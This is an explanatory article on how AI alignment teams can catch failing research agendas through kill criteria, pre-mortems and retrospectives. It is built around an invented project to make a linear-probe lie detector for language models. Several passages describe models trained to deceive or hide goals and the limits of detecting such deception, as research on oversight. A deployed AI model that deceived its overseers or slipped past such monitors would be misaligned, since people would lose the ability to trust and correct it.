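# Catching failing research agendas in AI alignment: kill criteria, pre-mortems and retrospectives

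## What a failing research agenda looks like, and the ways of catching it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people intend for them, including in situations unlike those they were trained on. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a satisfactory solution means knowing whether systems keep to the intended objectives under new conditions and being able to explain the failure when they do not. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three aims of alignment, which are reliability at assigned tasks, good social judgement and avoiding an AI takeover, and says that these may trade off against one another.

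Much of this work goes on inside research agendas, which are programmes of related projects that share one claim about how to solve a problem. The Shallow Review, a yearly survey of technical AI safety research, sorted the work of the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* says that an agenda spans many papers and organisations, and that similar methods, similar aims or a circle of collaborators may hold it together. Some have leaders and a plan, but some enormous ones have neither. The survey lists agendas known to be inactive in a "Graveyard".

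A single project has a question, a staff and an end date, and a bad enough answer ends it, but an agenda can continue after one of its projects fails. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* summarises the philosopher's general account of how this happens. Scientists work in programmes with a hard core that they do not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise. When an experiment goes wrong, they keep the core and revise the belt, concluding, for example, that the dataset was poor or the model was too small. Such explanations are often true, which is why an agenda should survive some failures, and also why it can continue after the evidence has stopped supporting it. Milestones and retrospectives make this easier to notice. A milestone is a stated result due by a stated date. A retrospective is a written account, after the work, of what the researchers tried, what happened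 and why.

### The probe project

Suppose five researchers have eighteen months to build a lie detector for language models, the systems behind chatbots. This example, which we will call the probe project, is invented, but its difficulties are real.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With activations *h*, weights *w* and constant *b*, the score is *w·h + b*. The team fits the weights on answers already labelled honest or lying, so that lies score high, and then picks a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

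The target is to catch 95% of lies while flagging only 1% of honest answers, on models and topics not used in training. A probe's weights fit only one model's internals, so testing on new models means that the team fixes its recipe (training data, choice of layer, and rule for setting the threshold) on some models and then applies it unchanged to others. The target is demanding, but individual alarms would still be unreliable even if a probe met it. Among 10,000 answers that include 100 lies, a probe that just met the target would catch 95 of the lies and also flag 99 of the 9,900 honest answers, so about half of its alarms would be false.

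An earlier probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, according to its developers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

The condition about unseen topics has a similar history. Lie probes often do very well on AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports scores above 0.96 on clean test sets but severe fragility once the data change. Adding varied writing styles to the training data brought detection on unseen styles back to about 0.98, so Kumar attributes the fragility to narrow training data rather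 than to the probes themselves. A team with a disappointing number in month nine has to work out the same thing, whether the idea or the dataset is at fault.

### Three ways of failing

The easiest failure to recognise is a clear negative result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active components. Researchers hope that each component matches a concept a person would recognise. The team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, and reasoned that if the method would eventually serve ambitious purposes, it should already do something new. So they chose a task that anyone could score, detecting harmful requests even when the user adds a jailbreak (text meant to get a model past its refusals), and tested on jailbreaks left out of the training data.

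Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks. A detector built on a single autoencoder component could not fit its training data. A detector built on about twenty components could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

The comparison with a simpler method makes this result clear. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising results misled them at first, and that the advantage vanished when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

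A project can fail clearly and still leave the future of its agenda a matter of judgement. The DeepMind team called its own findings "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and lowered the priority of autoencoder research only in light of several parallel negative results from other groups. It did not say that nobody should work on autoencoders, and it conceded that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

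Other work fails because its results are too ambiguous to count for or against the approach. Scoring a lie detector requires knowing which answers are lies, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be trying to mislead her, or it may have learned a reflex. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, which would make its false answer sincere. If a probe doesn't flag a lie in these cases, it may have missed one or it may be right.

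Cooney and colleagues checked seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One that was trained to believe its user is a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Earlier successes and failures on such models are therefore hard to interpret. This is arguably worse for the probe project than a clear negative result, because the project could run for eighteen months without producing a result that should change anyone's mind.

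The third way is that a team quietly replaces its original goal with an easier one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth applies the joke to the whole field, which is one researcher's judgment rather than a measurement, but the same thing can happen in a single project. Suppose that in month fourteen the probe catches 70% of lies on new topics and 97% on the old ones. The team writes up the old topics, then a refinement of the method, then an extension to longer conversations. Every paper is accurate, but the team gradually stops mentioning the original goal without ever deciding to abandon it.

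When a team changes its goal openly, outsiders can argue with the change. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems on which it could measure progress through proxy tasks. Nanda presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The reply *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly welcomes the change but warns that the harder a team optimises a proxy task, the further the task is likely to drift from the goal it stands for.

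Lie detection also has an example of researchers openly changing their aim. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a standard probe scored an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure. Across ten datasets, the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. They concluded that organisations should give up on a universal detector and match probes to the kinds of deception they fear. Readers can see what they dropped and why. If the probe project were as open, its funder would know that it had missed its target.

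### Two errors

Any practice for stopping research can make two errors: continuing work that will fail and stopping work that would have succeeded. A stricter rule reduces the first error but increases the second, and only better evidence reduces both. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects would succeed if they ran to the end. A lenient review that stops 80% of the projects that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed ends 64 failures early and loses 4 successes. A stricter review that stops 90% of the failures and 40% of the successes ends 72 failures early and loses 8 successes. The stricter review is better only if a success, after subtracting its remaining costs, is worth less than what two failures would waste by continuing. If successes are worth much more than that, a long list of failed projects may be a sign of a sensible policy.

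The second error is also harder to discover, because a cancelled project produces no result to compare with the decision. Lie probes are a rare case where we can see how it might happen. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested several detectors on models they had trained to hide something, after checking the models' written reasoning to confirm that the hidden belief was there. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Chance is 0.5. An established probe scored 0.52, and their own new probe scored 0.65. A team partway through its own probe project might well have stopped after reading this.

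Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 150,000 varied transcripts and tested them on seven of those hidden-goal models, plus one of their own. AUC was above 0.9 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. These results show that the June figures were a poor guide to what probes could do with more data and a different design. They do not prove that stopping in June would have been a mistake. The June probes had reached an AUC of 0.75 on this kind of model, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the change of measure. A much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny the lie when asked, also did about as well as the new probes on the typical model. And a high AUC is not the same as 95% caught at 1% false alarms.

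Both errors are harder to see in alignment than in most research. The systems that cause the most concern, highly capable ones with hidden aims of their own, may not exist yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't directly measure whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, so they have to work with proxies such as honesty tests and weaker models. A probe that works on today's models that were made to lie may fail on systems that deceive for their own ends, and a probe that fails today could work on those systems.

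Alignment research has no market test either. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it, adjusts the training and repeats, and customers eventually stay or leave. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment the equivalent of a failed product could be a dangerous system that its developers released because they believed it was safe, so it is too dangerous to learn by that kind of trial and error.

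Another problem is that too few people can judge the work. Bowkis and colleagues list choosing between research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments were evidence against it, but physicists needed Einstein's 1905 theory as well before they gave it up, even though hypotheses in physics are comparatively easy to test. Alignment researchers have less evidence to judge by. The Shallow Review found technical critiques of agendas somewhat rare, though by its own account its search probably missed many.

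### Where each practice falls in the eighteen months

Before month one, the team writes down its target and its kill criteria, which are the observations that will end or redirect the work if they turn up by a fixed date. In the same weeks it holds a pre-mortem, in which everyone assumes the project has failed and writes down why. Each researcher then estimates the probabilities of the main results, and the first experiments test the weakest step, here perhaps whether the labels are right. Go/no-go reviews follow at months six and twelve. These are scheduled decisions on whether the project gets money or staff for its next stage.

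Between reviews, some of the team describe cases in which the detector would miss a lie, and the others try to fix the detector. Alignment researchers call this the builder-breaker method. If one member works only on the theory of what counts as a lie, that work needs its own stopping rules, because it has no experiments that could come out badly. Around month twelve, while there is still time to change course, the team pays outsiders to look for flaws, through a commissioned review or a contest with prizes.

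In month eighteen, the group compares its final figures with the 95% and the 1% it announced at the start. If they fall short, it holds a blameless review to find out what made the errors likely, without punishing the people who report them. It then publishes its retrospective, which few groups do after a failure. A year or two later, the funder checks what became of the grant.

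## Setting the target and the stopping conditions before work starts

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, asks eight questions about every research programme it considers. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, drew up the list from his experience of industrial research. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* presents the list as a way of judging how much risk a project is worth. Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism*, on a Caltech site, has seven questions and treats Heilmeier's authorship as hearsay. ARPA-H (2024), DARPA's counterpart for health research, keeps the eight and adds others, including one about equitable access to the results.

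### Answering the questions for the probe project

Heilmeier first asks what the team is trying to do, and allows "absolutely no jargon" in the answer. The probe team might write that it wants a tool that looks inside a chatbot and alerts the operator whenever the chatbot states something it believes to be false. This wording is more demanding than "deception detection" because it commits the team to showing what a model believes. Researchers have often failed to show what a model believes, even when they had trained the model to lie.

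The team should next ask how people detect a model's lies today and where those methods fall short. An operator can read the model's written reasoning, compare how likely the model is to admit or deny a lie when asked, or use an existing probe. The team should name these baselines now, because researchers working on sparse autoencoders found out late that simpler methods did as well or better.

Heilmeier then asks what is new and why it should succeed. The team has to state its central claim, that lying leaves a similar trace in a model's activations whatever the topic, and that a probe trained on varied enough data can find it. Kumar's repair of a fragile probe with more varied writing styles offers some hope, but Natarajan and colleagues advise giving up on a universal detector. If the team cannot explain why its own probe should do better, it has learned something important from a morning's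 discussion.

Where lies are rare, about half of the alarms would be false even if the probe met its target, so a company that blocked every flagged answer would block about as many honest answers as lies. A safety team with time to read each flagged answer could still use the probe. The answer to "Who cares?" is therefore likely to be auditors, and the team building the probe should probably ask some of them what they need before it settles on 95% and 1%.

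The questions about risk, cost and time are quicker to answer. The labels may be wrong, the probe may learn to detect a writing style instead of lying, and a detector that works on models trained to lie may miss a model that lies for its own ends. Even if the probe appears to work, a developer might trust it too much. The project would cost 90 person-months (five researchers for eighteen months), plus computing. Reviews at months six and twelve would divide the funding into three stages of 30 person-months each.

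### The midterm and the final

Heilmeier's last question concerns the "mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success", and the team should spend the most time on it.

The target of catching 95% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, on unseen models and topics, doesn't fully specify the final test. An average of 95% over ten topics could mean 100% on nine of them and 50% on the tenth, which might be the one an auditor cares about. The team also has to decide who picks the unseen topics, because a researcher who has spent a year working with the probe will have a good idea of which ones suit it.

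The size of the test matters too. If the limit is 1% and the test includes 200 honest answers, a probe passes if it flags two or fewer of them. A probe that really flags 2% of honest answers, double the allowed rate, would still pass nearly a quarter of such tests. With 5,000 honest answers, the limit is 50 flags. The same probe would flag about 100, so it would almost never pass.

A good midterm is a smaller version of the final, for example one unseen model and two unseen topics with a lower pass mark. A project headed for failure would probably fail it. Midterms that measure activity, such as finishing the dataset or submitting a paper, are less useful because a project with no future can do both on time.

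Stopping after six months frees 60 person-months, stopping after twelve frees 30, and stopping after seventeen frees only five. But the team learns less from an early test, because the probe is still crude and a poor score may only reflect that.

### Writing a kill criterion

DARPA's list leaves open what happens to a project that fails its midterm. That is the job of a kill criterion.

The popular version of the idea comes from Annie Duke, a former professional poker player and author of *Quit*. The podcast Coaching for Leaders summarises her advice as choosing the criteria in advance, when emotions are less likely to sway you, and including "both a state and a date". In a McKinsey interview, *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, Duke explains that a target alone can do harm because people grade goals as pass or fail, so they keep going to avoid failing. Her example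 is a runner who broke her leg at mile eight of the 2019 London Marathon and ran on to the end. Duke recommends attaching some "unlesses" to every goal. The probe team therefore needs an "unless" to go with its targets of 95% and 1%.

One person deciding whether to leave a job may need only a state and a date. A research team also has to settle who decides and what happens next, because it has colleagues and a funder. The table compares a vague criterion for the probe project with one that people could apply.

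| Part | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How well the probe generalises | Share of lies caught and share of honest answers flagged, on two models and four topics that an outsider chose and the team has not used |
| Threshold | Disappointing results | Under 60% of lies caught on average, or over 2% of honest answers flagged |
| Date | Around the middle of the project | The last day of month twelve, with no changes to the recipe in the two weeks before |
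| Who decides | The team talks it over | A researcher outside the project, appointed by the funder in month one |
| What happens next | Rethink the approach | Work on the general detector stops; two people write up the result, and three start on a detector for one kind of deception |

A target or stopping condition has to name the exact measure. Cooney and colleagues' probes scored below 0.7 on hidden-goal models by balanced accuracy but above 0.7 by AUC, so a team that had written only "a score of at least 0.7" could have argued that the probes met the target or that they missed it.

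The last row is easy to leave out, but it may matter most for whether people follow the others. Five people who expect to lose their jobs after a bad result will find reasons to doubt it. Agreeing on the next step also makes it harder to change the goal quietly, because the funder knows that a move to a narrower detector means the general one failed.

### When a stopping test pays

A test is worth running only if its result could change what the team does and the money it saves outweighs the value of the good projects it stops.

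Suppose that 20% of projects like this one would succeed, and that 80% of those would pass the midterm, as would 30% of the rest. Out of 100 projects, 16 of the 20 future successes would pass, and so would 24 of the 80 future failures. Since 16 of the 40 projects that pass would succeed, a pass raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%. Four of the 60 projects that fail the midterm would succeed, so a fail lowers the chance to about 7%.

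Now suppose the next stage costs 3 and a success is worth 20, in any unit. The calculation leaves out money already spent because no decision can recover it. A funder who continues every project nets 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1 per project. A funder who continues only the projects that pass the test continues 40% of them and nets 0.4 × 20 − 3 = 5 on each, which averages 2 over all projects, twice the return from continuing every project.

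The gain comes entirely from the test's ability to tell good projects from bad. If the funder stopped half the projects at random, the average would fall to 0.5, because the typical project here is worth continuing. The test saves 60 × 3 = 180 in costs across the 100 projects and loses four successes worth 80 in total, for a net gain of 100, or 1 per project. If running the test costs more than 1 per project, the funder should skip it.

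Let *p* be the initial chance of success, *s* the share of future successes that pass the test, *f* the share of future failures that pass it, *V* the value of a success and *C* the cost of the next stage. Continuing regardless of the test result has an expected net value of *pV − C*. Continuing only after a pass has an expected net value of *psV − C(ps + (1 − p)f)*, minus the cost of the test.

The stage is worth doing when the chance of success is above *C/V*, here 3/20 or 15%. The team can therefore set its threshold at the score where it thinks its chance of final success drops to 15%. The 60% in the table is a guess that a probe still catching under 60% at month twelve has less than a 15% chance of reaching 95% by month eighteen.

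If a success is worth more than 45, the project should continue even after a failed test, because a 7% chance of success is then worth more than 3. If a success is worth less than 7.5, the project should stop even after a pass. In both cases the test is a waste of money because its result can't change the decision.

This matters for alignment, where people often think a success would be worth a great deal. One bad result may not be enough reason to stop such a project, but two might be. If a project fails two independent tests, each as good as the one above, its chance of success falls to 2%, and continuing makes sense only if a success is worth more than about 150. If it passes one test and fails the other, its chance of success is 16%, close to where it started.

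Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders rested on other groups' negative results as well as its own. A group can agree in writing beforehand to leave an approach if, for example, its own test fails and two other groups' tests fail on different data. The data need to differ because a flaw in a shared dataset could make all three tests fail.

The figures in this calculation are invented, and a real team would have to guess its own. The pass rate for projects that would eventually succeed is especially hard to learn, because stopped projects leave no result to check.

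### Experiments on committing in advance

The case for fixing the stopping rule at the start depends on people being bad at deciding whether to stop once they have put a year into something. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. A level-headed team could manage without a rule set in advance, because it could wait for the midterm result, do the same arithmetic then and stop if its chances were too low.

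Pala, Vriens and Vennix describe a typical experiment in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. Students read about a supermarket chain and played a board member who strongly supported a discounting strategy. They wrote a paragraph in its favour and chose how much to invest, up to €1 million. Then they all learned that the strategy was doing badly and chose again.

Students with no help invested about €624,000 the second time, down from €774,000. Those given a list of factors that the company should monitor invested about €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affect one another invested about €433,000. Only the difference between the diagram group and the group with no help was statistically significant by the usual standard, and the averages cover 116 of the 168 students who took part. It is also unclear how much the students should have invested, since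 a sensible board member might give a struggling strategy more time. Still, researchers use roughly this method to measure whether a technique helps people abandon a failing strategy.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for reducing commitment to a failing choice. One of the three that worked best is close to a kill criterion. People set minimum targets and agreed that missing them would lead to a change of policy. The other two were making a bad outcome less threatening and judging people on how they decided rather than on the outcome. As Pala and colleagues recount, holding people accountable for the outcome made them more committed to the failing choice, and asking them to list the pros and cons of each option was not among the techniques that helped.

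Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product, and tested five aids to that decision. Better information about uncertainty and possible bad outcomes did not help much, nor did information about other uses for the money or asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch. Committing at launch to a predetermined stopping rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. No aid completely removed the bias toward keeping the product.

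Pala and colleagues attribute the weak effect of information to managers who distort it to justify carrying on. That would explain why the best aids left the original manager the least to interpret.

The two studies disagree about whether self-written rules work. Simonson and Staw's participants did better when they set their own minimum targets, but Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's executives were hardly helped by writing their own rules. Perhaps the executives chose lenient rules, or felt free to reinterpret a rule they had written themselves. So the cautious choice for the probe team is to let the funder or an outside researcher set the pass mark, and to let someone outside the team apply it.

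*Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) found a setting in which keeping the same decision-maker worked better than bringing in a new one. Projects were presented from the start as real options, which are small investments that buy the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger one later. People who had seen a project in this form gave more weight to later bad news, and they escalated less than newcomers did. So the way a team describes its plan may matter as much as who judges it. For example, a team could say it will gather evidence for six months and then use a test to decide whether to continue, instead of saying it will build a lie detector in eighteen months, even if the work is identical.

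These findings may not be reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of repeated psychology experiments, lists one attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw. That attempt tested the findings on accountability and failed to replicate them. The atlas lists no attempt to replicate the finding on minimum targets, which matters most here.

The underlying bias, escalation of commitment, is also in doubt. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment started the field by reporting that people invested more in a failing choice when they were personally responsible for it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* also records a 2022 replication with mixed results, and *A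 Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

Duke prefers evidence from outside the laboratory. She told McKinsey about a website where the economist Steven Levitt offered to toss a coin for people who could not decide whether to leave a job or a relationship. Those who quit were happier two and six months later, and she concludes that people who feel torn have usually waited too long. But in her account, the quitters include some who left on their own initiative rather than because of the coin, and they may have had the most to gain. The finding also may not apply to research projects, since ending one is very different from leaving a bad job.

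The experiments give modest and rather shaky support for committing in advance, and they involve investments and products, not research. Whatever they show, a written criterion also lets a funder check afterwards whether the team did what it said it would.

### How criteria go wrong

The most obvious failure is that the team moves the threshold. Suppose the probe catches 55% of lies in month twelve, someone notices that one of the four topics was unusually hard, and without that topic the figure is 63%. The objection may be right, but nobody would have examined the topics so closely if the first figure had been 65%. A reasonable rule is that the team may change a criterion before it sees the results, if it gives a written reason, and that only the outside researcher may change it afterwards.

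A faulty measurement can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The probe whose code Cooney and colleagues corrected would have passed an 80% threshold before the correction and failed it afterwards. So if a decision depends on a number, someone else should recompute it first, particularly when the number is favorable.

Tests can also be too easy. A midterm on clean data resembling the training set would let almost any lie probe through. Suppose it passes 95% of future successes and 90% of future failures. With the costs and values used above, the average return rises only from 1 to 1.07, and the test probably costs more than it gains. Teams have a reason to choose easy tests, since passing secures the next stage of funding, and funders who want good news for their own boards may not object.

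Criteria can also fail because nobody enforces them. If the funder in the example overrules half of the failed tests, chosen roughly at random, the return drops from 2 to 1.5, losing half of the test's benefit. Overruling is easy when the only people who remember the criterion are the ones it would stop. It is harder if the criterion is in the grant agreement, and if the next payment requires the outside researcher's signature.

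A more basic objection is that research shouldn't have strict stopping rules. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review of the US energy agency that borrowed DARPA's methods, cites work by Manso. He argues that short-term rewards and strict termination work well for improving a known technology, but that searching for a new one requires tolerance of failure and a long horizon because early failures are normal. ARPA-E lets its programme directors change milestones, budgets and timelines while projects are running.

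The objection is partly right, but most projects contain both kinds of work. Raising the probe's score on familiar topics is improvement, and a strict pass mark suits it. Getting the recipe to work on an unfamiliar model is closer to exploration, and a low score in month six is weak evidence about what is possible. For that part, the team could base its stopping criterion on what it has learned, and stop if the experiments have not shown by month twelve whether the failures come from the labels, the training data or the idea itself.

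## Running a pre-mortem on a research plan

A kill criterion can only cover a failure that somebody has thought of. The pre-mortem is an exercise for thinking of more failures and getting people to mention the ones they have already noticed. The psychologist Gary Klein, who invented it, argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that many projects fail because people with doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning.

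Klein demonstrated this reluctance at a masterclass in 2022. He gave the participants time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott (2023), who works at the US research organisation MITRE, recalls noticing oddities in the order of events and saying nothing.

### Klein's procedure

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
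3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would usually keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
5. After the meeting the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

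A pre-mortem differs from an ordinary discussion of risks because the leader announces in step 2 that the plan has failed. Participants who explain that failure are only doing the exercise, whereas answering "what might go wrong?" would mean criticising a colleague's plan.

Klein describes a project to give military planners faster algorithms for air campaigns. In the pre-mortem, a member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would not fit easily on some of the laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for results. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

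McDermott says the exercise can take less than half an hour, and recommends giving people two minutes to write and asking them for more specific reasons than "budget, time, or management". Contractors at US Department of Energy sites use a slower version, which EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) describes. They invite a few "wild card" members from outside the project, allow up to 20 minutes of silent writing, and work out remedies as a group. Each person can then mark the three risks that worry them most. The session takes about three hours, which is still very little time for a project of 90 person-months.

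### The probe team's session

The probe team's five researchers meet before month one, along with the outside researcher who will apply the kill criteria and an auditor who might use the probe. Koller and Lovallo, who write about business decisions, advise against letting the chief executive or the project's champion run the session, so the outside researcher runs it. She tells the group that it is the end of month eighteen, the probe has missed its target and no auditor wants it.

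The seven people write for fifteen minutes, and their lists include these stories:

- Many of the models trained to lie never believed what the team assumed they believed. The team noticed in month ten and spent the rest of the project relabelling.
- Simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny the lie worked as well as the probe, but nobody tried it until month fifteen.
- Auditors could not run the probe because developers would not let them see their models' activations.
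- One model had written nearly all the lies in the training data. The researcher who collected them knew this was a weakness, but the data had been the team leader's idea.
- The funder lost interest.

Before anyone proposes a remedy, the group asks what the first sign of each failure would have been and when the team could have seen it. Checking labels doesn't require a finished probe, so the team could have caught the first failure by month three. This gives it a kill criterion for the end of that month. The outside researcher will draw 200 answers labelled as lies and look for independent evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, that the model believed otherwise. If she finds it for fewer than 160, the team will stop work on the general detector and spend the rest of that stage building a set of answers it can be confident are lies.

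In response to the story about the simpler method, the team will run that method in month one instead of month fifteen and add another criterion. If by month twelve the probe does not catch at least ten percentage points more of the lies than the simpler method, at the same false alarm rate and on topics the probe has not seen, the team will write up the simpler method for auditors and stop.

The team can address the access problem before the project starts. One researcher will ask several auditors whether they can get activations. If they can't, the team will have to design the probe for developers' own safety staff or choose another project. The team also agrees to collect lies from several models. It does nothing about the risk that the funder loses interest, which it can neither predict nor prevent.

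Kill criteria drawn only from a list of failures will tend to stop too much work. *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a ShadowBox Training course that Klein teaches, includes a "double-barreled" variant that weighs risk against inaction. The probe team could adapt this for a second round, in which members imagine that they stopped at month twelve and a rival succeeded a year later with the same approach. If several people write that the rival used far more varied training data, the team should find out what more data would do before ending the work because of a low score.

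### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites a single experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). It concerns prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. According to Klein, this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment did not show this. People who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. If a team lists thirteen reasons instead of ten, the extra three could be the best on the list or padding.

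The mistaken version has spread widely. EFCOG repeats it, and *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) passed it on to people who design machine-learning systems. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) has nearly the same passage without the word "correctly", but still describes a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons.

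### Confidence and the quality of the reasons

Klein later helped test the method in a study of 178 university students, who assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010). According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

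Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and confidence ratings alone can't show whether they were. The later rise in confidence is a reason to write kill criteria before discussing remedies, as the probe team did, because by the end of a good session people may feel they have solved problems they have only talked about.

Pre-mortems seem to lower confidence because people imagine failure, not just because they think about the future. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. Some explained why it had failed, some explained why it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who explained the failure showed a different change in confidence from those who did the unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing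 the pre-mortem alone and doing it in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, tested whether the reasons for failure that pre-mortems produce are any good. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either pre-mortems or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan, which was to add a fuse to a torpedo so that it could explode near its target instead of having to hit it. Experts who did not know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

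The scenario came from a real case, so the experts could check which teams had anticipated the serious risks that people missed at the time. The pre-mortem teams did better at this too. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing the word "correctly" in Klein's claim. But 101 people make at most 25 teams, so each method had only about a dozen teams. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

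Brainstorming may also be a weak baseline. Later experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people evaluating their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure or solutions they produced. Among 82 people with a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments the methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with a spare afternoon might try both.

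The longest record of real use comes from the Savannah River nuclear site, where EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. The users did this evaluation themselves, and they always ran the pre-mortem first, so later reviews could add only what it had missed. Teams found the other 26%, which may be more useful to know about, only when they went through the project again, activity by activity.

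### Whether people act on what they find

A better list of risks helps little unless the team changes what it does. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets (a later account gives 52) worked in small teams on six field challenges. They held a short pre-mortem before half of the challenges and planned as usual for the rest. With the pre-mortem, they made fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and took no longer overall.

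Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested a related exercise on 119 teams of three who had to solve a fictional murder. Some teams first spent five to seven minutes discussing what they expected, what result they wanted, and what might help or hinder them. They solved an average of 9.20 of the 20 puzzles, against 8.03 for teams that started without a discussion. The exercise gives more weight to success than a pre-mortem does, and the study can't show whether the particular questions mattered or whether any discussion would have helped. The researchers also excluded three teams whose notes did not show that they had done the exercise properly, but had no such check for the other group, which may have inflated the difference.

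Longer projects give less encouraging results. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people) that held pre-mortems early in year-long game projects. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. One of the main reasons they listed was that the game was too complex, with too many levels, for example, but few teams simplified their game. Because all ten teams held a pre-mortem, we can't tell whether they would have simplified even less without one. But they apparently found it easier to add precautions than to give up part of what they wanted to build, and a research team with an ambitious target could easily do the same.

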